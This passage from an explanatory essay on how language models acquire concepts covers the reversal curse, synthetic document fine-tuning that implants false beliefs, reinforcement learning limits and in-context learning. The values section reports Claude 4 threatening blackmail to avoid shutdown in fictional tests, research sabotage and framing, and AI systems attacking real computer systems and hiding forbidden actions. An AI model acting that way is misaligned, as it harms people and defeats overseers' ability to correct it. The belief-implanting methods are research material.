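| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Actions of the torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings that are most closely correlated with vision in people. This correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Gemini over PaLM. They take this as a sign that training on images helps, but warn that the companies disclose too little about training to isolate the effect.

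Training on images probably helped GPT-4, but we can't tell from the study how much. GPT-4's gap for taste almost disappeared, even though photographs don't convey taste and human ratings for taste are almost uncorrelated with those for sight (0.01). Gemini was also trained on images, but its ratings stayed far from people's on everything in the table, including sight. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 in general, so it may have learned more from the text.

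These are also old models. Larger, more recent ones come closer to people's answers when asked directly for such ratings. But when they produce words freely, they still don't draw on sensory and social experience the way people do. Apparently the models contain the information but use it less than people would.

A model can pass a rating test by learning from what people write about their experiences, without being able to apply the concept to anything. A text-only model may know that touch matters for mangoes, but it can't tell a ripe mango from a hard one, because it gets no information about how the mango feels when squeezed. Colour used to pose the same problem, but a model that accepts images can now judge from a photograph whether the mango is yellow. Nobody has a collection of recorded squeezes, smells or muscular effort nearly as large as the collection of photographs, so the data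 for those concepts are still mostly missing.

### Skills that nobody can practise in bulk

A model can learn some skills that aren't in its training text by practicing them through reinforcement learning. This requires a way to score the attempts. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that it also requires "grindability", meaning that the model can make a huge number of attempts from the same starting point.

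Patel's evidence comes from computer use, meaning tasks such as ordering something from a website or submitting a tax return. It is easy to check whether an order went through, yet when he wrote in June 2026, models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at programming. A company can make a thousand identical copies of a programming project and have a thousand agents work on them at once. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Companies instead build imitations of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. Patel grants that progress is slow for other reasons too, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up. He expects the problem to shrink once models can build the imitations themselves.

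An imitation election seems harder to build. Patel's other examples are starting a business, winning court cases and trading at a profit. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same campaign with one speech changed.

Suppose a new sales pitch raises the chance of winning a contract from 50% to 55%, a worthwhile gain for any company. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to try the old and new pitches about 1,600 times each. A simulator might run those trials in an afternoon, but a company that makes two pitches a week would need about 30 years, and its customers would change during that time.

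People also don't get 1,600 tries at selling things or winning elections, yet they learn to do both. Lyndon Johnson, one of Patel's examples, became extremely good at politics after a handful of campaigns. He could learn from much more than the results, including the look on a senator's face or the reason somebody gave for changing sides. Whether the data contain a skill therefore depends partly on how much the learner can extract from each experience, and Patel's argument depends on models extracting very little during training.

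The AI companies are betting that they can get round this. If a model practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments, it may become good at planning and recovering from mistakes in general, and take those habits into politics or business. Patel rightly regards this as an open empirical question. His main evidence against such transfer is a remark by Amodei that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of the text, and a model could easily have trouble with length while transferring its skills well between subjects.

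In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but see a growing chasm between its abilities on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. We would expect this if Patel is right, but the chasm is difficult to measure, because whatever makes a task hard to score in training also makes it hard to score in a test. For example, a company can't easily find out whether its model gives better political advice than last year's.

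### A proof that nobody had written

Where checking is possible, models have gone well beyond the solutions in their training data. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had been open for 167 years. It states that, apart from some trivial exceptions, every zero of the zeta function is a complex number whose real part is exactly 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

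Claude had no published proof to recall, and there was good reason to think that rearranging familiar arguments wouldn't be enough. Terence Tao had said in March, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

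Alpöge's note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of what was new in the proof. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that uses repeated roots to settle an analogous problem about polynomials. For example, (x − 2)² has the root 2 twice, so its derivative, 2(x − 2), is also zero at 2. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge had two ideas, one of them new, that combined well in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where Stepanov's method might work. In that setting, the repeated root would be replaced by a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or about a thousand for a sum over the numbers up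 to a million. Alpöge singled out that suggestion as the one that would astonish mathematicians.

After that, he says, Claude got far ahead of him. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports a footnote in which he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

Mathematicians will need time to establish how much of the proof is new. OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that proof full of things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the November proof was that its ingredients were completely different. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Claude also shares credit for the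 new ideas with the very good mathematician who chose the direction. But even on a cautious reading, Claude supplied steps that weren't in the literature and that Alpöge hadn't thought of.

This is consistent with the trouble models have with birthdays. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, which are in the training text along with centuries of work on how to reason from them, so a model with enough skill can derive the proof. Nobody can derive Adam Kalai's birthday from anything. Mathematics also suits trial and error about as well as any subject can. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can easily try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that pass. The proof is strong evidence that a model can find things nobody put into its data, but only weak evidence that it can do the same for elections. Understanding AI raises the possibility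 that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The same project included the open-ended task of explaining the proof to people, which went much less well. Claude's description in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it because nobody could read it. Models can do better when people guide them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes another of OpenAI's October results, a proof that certain exceptions called Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist. Within weeks, mathematicians were using models to find simpler versions. Ben Green of Oxford got a particularly elegant one from conversations with OpenAI's Astra, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, helped bring it down to three pages.

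## Teaching a concept by training

If a model's training data lack a concept, developers can teach it with further training. The employer in the earlier example, which requires two signatures on expense claims above £75, could fine-tune a model on the staff handbook as it stands. It could also have another model write thousands of training documents that mention the rule, such as emails, audit reports and meeting minutes. It could train the model on questions and answers about particular claims ("Can Priya approve this £90 dinner by herself?"), or let the model process claims and use reinforcement learning to reward the right decisions. All of these methods change the weights, but a model that can recite the handbook may still approve a £90 claim with only one signature.

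### Facts that work in one direction

A handbook probably states the rule once, in one order, and a model trained on it may not be able to use the rule in the other order. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure, called the reversal curse, in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given her name, the models could then identify what she had directed, but given the title, they were no more likely to produce her name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

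This happens because training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors in predicting the film after the name. The model never has to predict the name after the film during training, so training never adjusts the weights to make that prediction more likely.

A fair test of the reversal curse needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by". People often summarise the curse as a model trained on "A is B" failing on "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this is misleading, because "B is A" may not follow. For example, "a robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin.

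The reversal curse still affects ordinary training in 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 19,800 invented facts stated in both directions and 200 stated in only one. Although the two-way facts showed that these relations can be reversed, the model got almost none of the 200 right backwards. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, also scored close to zero on three other sets of facts after ordinary fine-tuning.

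Changing the training task to masking helps. The software hides part of a sentence and the model has to fill the gap, so it sometimes has to work out the director from the film. With a form of masking, Gemma got 45% of the reversed celebrity facts right, and 16.7% of the comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). BERT, an older and much smaller model that reads text in both directions at once, got 86.4% and 60.2% on the same tests. But both models fell to 0% if the researchers never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so they could answer the reversed question only if training had made them predict that name.

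Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the networks' internal activity and found that it differed about as much between a fact and its reverse as between two different facts. They think the models store two separate entries instead of one fact that can be read either way. But their method could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failures to the order of the words in training, and finds that models trained on both orders do almost equally well in both directions. The models therefore don't seem to misunderstand what an inverse is. The employer can fix the problem by including both "Claims above £75 need two signatures" and "Two signatures are needed for claims above £75" in the documents. The curse is a weak objection to the claim that a model can learn any concept,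 but it shows that a model can learn a sentence in training without learning everything that obviously follows from it.

### Inferring what no document states

Models can also learn things that no training example states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places with made-up names. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no example identified it as Paris or mentioned France. For each place, they left out cities within 2,000 km so that the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbour, and they added noise to the distances so that the figures wouldn't match those from pretraining.

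The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model had no distances in its prompt and could not write a chain of thought, yet across ten fine-tuning runs it consistently beat a baseline designed to account for lucky guesses. Its distance estimates were off by an average of 283 km for cities of the kind it had trained on, and by more for cities nearer to the hidden place.

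Four other tasks asked for different kinds of inference. In the first, models trained on individual coin flips could say that a coin was biased. In the second, models trained on pairs such as 19 and 6 could write out the rule (divide by three and round down) and work backwards from a result to the number that produced it. The third task mixed two functions without any hint that there were two. The fourth gave whether sums of hidden bits were odd or even and asked for the individual bits.

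The models beat the baselines on all five tasks, but the baselines were low. There were 19 functions, for example, so a model that named one at random would be right about 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks given to both models. The researchers describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated structures.

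There are two likely reasons why a model can identify Paris from distances but can't reverse a sentence. First, the questions about City 50337 put its name first, as the training examples did, so the model didn't have to reverse anything. Second, knowing the city's location helps the model predict its training examples. It saw 5,045 of them for each hidden city. Memorising them one by one takes a lot of space and doesn't help with the next distance, whereas placing the city near Paris makes all of them easier to predict. Working out the reverse of one sentence about a film director has no similar benefit.

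A person with a globe and some string would need far fewer examples. Two distances leave two possible places, and a third normally shows which is right, though noise might perhaps require a few more. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test how few examples the model needed, so it may have needed fewer than 5,045. Their tasks also used ideas the model had already learned, such as the location of Paris and division by three. The model only had to learn which of these a new name referred to. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether models can infer much more complex structures this way.

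Still, the result suggests that an employer who has never written down the £75 rule could teach it to a model by training on thousands of old claims and their decisions. For the same reason, deleting every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it, because the model could infer it from the hints that remain.

### Forty thousand documents about a cake

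If one statement of a fact is too few to teach it, developers can use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of varied documents that take the new fact for granted, and the developers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply this changes what a model will say and do. Most of the facts it used were false, so the model couldn't already believe them. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

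For each fact, the researchers wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, with supporting background and consequences. Another model turned the description into academic papers, news articles, textbooks and so on, then criticised and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without the web pages and the tag, Llama tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

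They tested 24 facts with tasks that never asked about the facts directly. For the cakes, they told the model to write software for a smart oven, asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget (hotter ovens wear out sooner). The model's answers usually fitted the false temperature, so it could apply the fact to problems only distantly related to the documents. This worked largely because the documents were varied. Training on paraphrases of the same description generalized less well, and so did editing particular weights directly, which often changed one consequence of a fact but not others.

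The beliefs also held up fairly well when challenged. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly lowered its agreement with the false facts. When a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the trained model often responded with counterarguments that cited details from the invented documents. In a separate experiment, letting the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently change its answers. One chain of thought mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still ended with 450°F.

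How well the method worked depended on how plausible the claim was. It worked well for believable recent events, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and for technical errors that only an expert would notice. It worked much less well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which the force falls to an eighth when the distance doubles (it really falls to a quarter). The model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

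This resistance is reasonable, since the documents about gravity had to outweigh everything else in the model's training data about physics. But the same resistance would make it harder to teach a model a true discovery that overturned something basic.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers picked out most of the false facts, but none of the invented events from after the model's training cutoff and only two of the five from before it. A difference in internal activity doesn't prove that the model disbelieves something, because synthetic documents have quirks of style that the classifier may detect. The behavioural scores may also make the beliefs look more definite than they were, because a language model judged the answers and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones.

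A later experiment tried to get the same effect with less training per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to treat any text inside a special tag in its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact. But when challenged repeatedly, the model abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

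### Questions and answers can teach guessing

Training a model on the questions people will ask about an expense rule, with the right answers, may be more direct than training it on thousands of documents, but it can also make the model less accurate on other subjects. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and answers, and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the ones that matched what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to give false answers about other things, roughly in proportion to how many it had learned.

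A plausible explanation is that such training rewards the model for answering a question when nothing in its weights supports the answer. For example, it learns to produce a date when asked for a stranger's birthday. Stopping the training early reduced the damage, but the model then failed to learn many of the new facts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training on documents with training on chats. They wanted to teach Claude its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They took several sets of documents about the constitution and turned each document into a chat, with an invented user question and the document, lightly reworded, as the answer. Models trained on the documents did better than models trained on the chats at recalling facts and at not making them up. The two groups differed much less on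 open-ended questions about values.

Their explanation is similar. A model picks up most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, and learns from chats how to use that knowledge. If a chat contains something new to the model, the model may learn either that it is true or that assistants invent things when asked about the subject. They admit they don't fully understand why documents work better.

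Questions and answers are more useful for showing a model how to use a fact it has already learned. An employer could use documents to teach the £75 rule, then add examples in which the assistant checks the amount, counts the signatures and sends the claim back. If the examples are too similar, the model may learn only that kind of case, as Olmo 3 did with the MuSR puzzles. Any further training can also damage the model's existing abilities.

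### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score attempts, whereas documents and worked examples require someone to supply the right answer. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each score with the group's average. The software then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

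So the method only works if the model already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, about one group in 125,000 will. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning didn't teach new ways of reasoning to the models they tested. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models. With hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it already had, but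 narrowed the range it would try.

Researchers at NVIDIA replied that the training runs had been too short, and reported that much longer ones produced solutions the original model never found. Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. A single random attempt was right 23.5% of the time on average, but the model had failed the first test because only its most probable answer was counted. Much of the gain from a short run came from putting answers in the expected format. Longer training also improved the reasoning itself, though modestly.

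Those 29 problems were a poor test of whether training adds new abilities, because the original model could nearly solve them already. Pass@k with a large k is also lenient because it allows many tries at each problem, just as talkie had 100 tries at each Python problem, so a high score may be due largely to lucky guesses.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses groups in which every attempt fails. Its method uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of what the model can do, then gives the model a little guidance from a teacher on a few of those problems. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the new line of reasoning. Pass@256 improved more consistently in models trained with the guidance than in models trained without it. The training extended what the models could do, but part of the new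 ability came from the teacher, much as the written steps did for parity.

The two sides are probably closer than they look. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". That would be a small change to the model, but it could make a large difference to which tasks the model can finish. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and would almost certainly fail even with 256 tries. If training raises the figure to 99.9%, the model will succeed nine times in ten. The original model could already do each step, but nobody using it would have said that it could do the task.

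For this reason, results on short problems may be weak evidence about long ones. No one would expect a base model to produce the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in 256 attempts. But this doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the proof, since the model that produced it also had far more pretraining than the small models in these experiments, and Alpöge steered it.

### Values as a hard case

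An AI company also wants its models to behave well. Good behavior is a concept in the sense used here because it has to apply to situations nobody foresaw, and it is harder to teach than an expense rule. If every training example shows an assistant declining to blackmail an engineer, the examples fit both "do not harm people to get your way" and "do not blackmail engineers", and a test about blackmail can't show which rule the model learned.

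In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 acted as an agent with access to a company's emails and learned that the man about to shut it down was having an affair. It sometimes threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction.

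They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes:

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
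| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very like the test, made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The model was also trained on examples of giving advice, which were quite unlike the test because the user had the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. These examples worked as well as 28 times as much test-like material.

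Training on advice also generalized better. On a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on test-like dilemmas brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in size and in many other ways.

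Moving from action to advice was not enough by itself. In the last stage of preparing the advice, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. When the researchers left that stage out, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the kind of situation. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasoning alone was responsible for the lower rate.

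Training on documents also helped. In one experiment, texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also described a method in which a model trains on documents explaining its intended principles before it sees any examples of good behaviour. Models that then train on identical examples can end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. This would be expected if the examples fit several rules and the documents influence which one the model learns.

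A model can know a set of values without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a different name.

Seven months later, Anthropic's own assessment was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to give a model the values its makers want, but attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behavior only in a narrow set of contexts.

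This doesn't contradict the May results, which came from a few tests on older models. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that they couldn't rule out serious misbehaviour in situations their tests didn't cover. By then Anthropic had been using their methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward, but Lindsey lists recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

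## Teaching a concept with examples in the prompt

Most people who use a language model can't change its weights, but anyone can put examples in its prompt. The employer with the £75 rule could paste in 20 old expense claims, each followed by its decision, then a new claim without a decision. In-context learning happens if the old decisions help the model with the new claim.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as any case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text, including working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Learning from labelled examples is a narrow case under this definition. Researchers have studied it more than any other kind, probably because they can easily control what a list of examples contains.

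Researchers became interested in this kind of teaching in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could do new tasks when its prompt included a few examples. Nobody had trained it specifically to do this, so researchers wanted to know where the ability came from. They soon proposed two explanations, which have different implications for whether a prompt can teach a model something new.

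### Selecting a task or running a procedure

According to the selection account, the model uses the examples to identify which of the tasks it already knows the user wants. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, note that a document tends to stick to one subject and format, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is in to predict the text well. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", it may infer a list of capitals and continue with another capital. Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries, so the examples fit a list of largest cities too. Adding "Australia: Canberra" rules that out, because Canberra is not Australia's largest city.

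Bayes' rule describes this kind of inference:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

The first factor on the right is how common the task was in training. Suppose a rival task was 1,000 times as common as the intended one, but each example is four times as likely under the intended task. After five examples, the two tasks are about equally probable, since 4⁵ is 1,024. After ten, the intended task is about 1,000 times as probable. But if the intended task never occurred in training, the first factor is zero, and no number of examples can raise the task's probability above zero.

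Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. The networks could learn from examples in a prompt, although their training contained no such prompts. Like large models, they were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better without any. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to full-size language models.

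On the learning account, training has given the model a general procedure for fitting a rule to data, which it applies to the examples in the prompt. Garg et al. (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, showed that a transformer can acquire such a procedure. They trained transformers from scratch on lists of inputs and outputs instead of text. In the simplest case, each input was a row of numbers and each output was a weighted sum of them, with new random weights for every list. To predict the next output, the network had to work out the weights from the earlier examples in the list. Its predictions on new functions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the standard statistical method. Garg et al. got similar results when decision trees or small neural networks generated the outputs.

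*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as learning a learning algorithm. Least squares takes a set of examples and returns a prediction for a new case, and training has produced a procedure that does the same. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) investigated which procedure it might be and found that transformers can carry out standard procedures for linear problems.

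The two accounts are closer than they look. There are infinitely many linear functions, so the network can't have memorised a list of them. But applying Bayes' rule to all linear functions at once, treating moderate weights as more likely than huge ones, gives a method very similar to least squares. We can therefore describe the same network as selecting from an infinite family of tasks or as running a learning procedure. For a user, the width of that family matters more than the choice of description.

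Neither account fully explains in-context learning in real language models. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, point out that theories of selection usually assume the model has learned the distribution of language almost perfectly. The experiments with functions use training data arranged to teach in-context learning, unlike web text.

### Random labels and flipped labels

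The most surprising evidence for selection came from examples with random labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 sets of questions. Some sets involved classifying a text, for instance as positive or negative, and others were multiple choice. Each prompt had 16 examples. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative", scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

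Even labels that were always wrong did little harm. One model kept 92% of the benefit of the examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. Another, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

The examples helped in other ways. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Using more than eight examples added little, whether the labels were right or wrong.

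We would expect this result if the models were selecting a task they already knew. A model that can already recognise a glowing review only needs the examples to show that the text is a review and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A fair test of learning needs shuffled labels as a control, and here the control shows that the models learned very little from the pairing of texts and labels. But every task in the study was of a familiar type. If the examples taught an invented word such as "tarvel", a model given random labels would have no way to work out what the word meant.

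In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would follow systematically wrong labels. The prompt contained 16 good reviews labeled "negative" and 16 bad ones labeled "positive". The researchers still marked the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings, so a model's score would stay high if it ignored the examples and fall well below 50% if it followed them.

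OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that models become able to override what they learned in training as they get larger. That is broadly right, but they classed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a small model because it behaved like one, so size can't be the whole explanation.

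They also tried "foo" and "bar" as labels, which gave the model no hint about the task. This hurt performance a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller versions of PaLM stayed near chance, while the largest scored well above it. This shows that large models use the pairing of texts and labels, though they mostly learned which new label went with a category they already knew.

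Training PaLM to follow instructions made it better at learning new labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at giving up the usual meanings of familiar ones. The instruction-trained versions never fell below chance with flipped labels. An employer whose forms use "approved" to mean "sent for approval" may therefore do better with a new word.

A second study from 2023, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that labels also affected the performance of open models. When LLaMA and Falcon models could do a task, flipping the labels in the examples usually made them significantly worse at it.

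### How far a small transformer can go beyond its training

Experiments on small transformers can separate selection from learning more clearly, because the researchers know everything the network has seen. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of different linear functions in the training data while keeping the total amount of data the same. With up to about 64 functions, the network in effect memorized them, doing as well as possible on those functions but failing to learn new ones. With enough functions, it could learn new ones from examples. In a smaller version of the network, this change came at around 2,900 functions, and beyond that it learned much like a network trained on a new function every time.

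The same network design can either select a function it saw in training or learn a new one from the examples in the prompt, depending on how varied its training was. Selecting is still the best possible strategy for the functions in its training data, and the network became more general because it didn't fully follow that strategy.

A network that can learn new functions may still be limited to one family of them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on a mix of linear functions that depend on all 20 inputs and linear functions that depend on only two. Given 16 examples, the network identified the family and predicted about as well as networks trained on that family alone. But a network trained only on functions that depend on two inputs did badly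 on those that depend on all 20.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves. It could fit either one, but its predictions were erratic when they added a line to a wave. If the sum was mostly line or mostly wave, the network did reasonably well by treating the sum as the nearer of the two. It also did badly on waves much faster or slower than nearly all those in its training data. They conclude that in-context learning may owe more to what the training data covers than to any general ability of transformers.

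Language models are trained on a much wider range of data than the small transformers. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which language models continued series of numbers, in some cases correctly combining a steady trend with seasonal ups and downs. This pattern is similar to the sum of a line and a wave, which the small transformers couldn't fit. Web text contains many sales figures that rise over time and peak every December, so the language models' success is consistent with Yadlowsky and colleagues' explanation.

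A task can also be missing from the training data while its parts are present. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) applies the selection account to this case. A model can't select a task that had zero probability in training, but it may be able to carry out a plan made of familiar steps, such as extracting a field from a form, converting it and checking the result. Errors in the steps add up, so one unfamiliar step can make the whole task fail. The theory assumes that somebody supplies the plan and doesn't cover how a model might find one.

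Talkie's one-line Python programs, which were often small changes to code in its prompt, may be a simple case of this.

### Curves from a few points

More recent experiments test full-size language models on randomly generated concepts, which the models can't have memorised. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (February 2026) gave models between 0 and 49 points from a random function and asked for its value at a new point. The main models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. For each number of inputs from one to four, they drew 200 functions from each of four families, which differed in how smooth the functions were and how quickly they changed. They added random noise to every value.

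The study compared the models with two simpler methods. One copies the value of the nearest point in the prompt. The other, Gaussian-process regression, is a statistical method that does about as well as possible when it is given the family the function came from. The models' errors fell as the number of examples grew, and were generally close to those of the regression and well below those of copying. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but there was no significant difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion models.

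Beating the copying method is a weaker result than it sounds, because in the settings Akata and colleagues give, the noise varied as much as the functions themselves. A copied value includes its own noise, so always guessing the average would do at least as well. Even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the typical error of guessing the average by only about 29%. The match with Gaussian-process regression is better evidence, especially since the regression was given the family of functions and the models had to infer it, but so much noise left little room for the two to differ.

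Akata and colleagues also examined which kinds of function the models' predictions were biased towards. The predictions fitted rough, jagged functions better than smooth ones. Part of this result comes from the analysis, because a statistical method that assumes smooth functions also appeared biased towards rough ones when analysed the same way. After a correction, some predictions fitted smooth functions better, though the models still appeared biased towards functions that change quickly. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models' bias towards smooth functions.

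### Longer rules are harder

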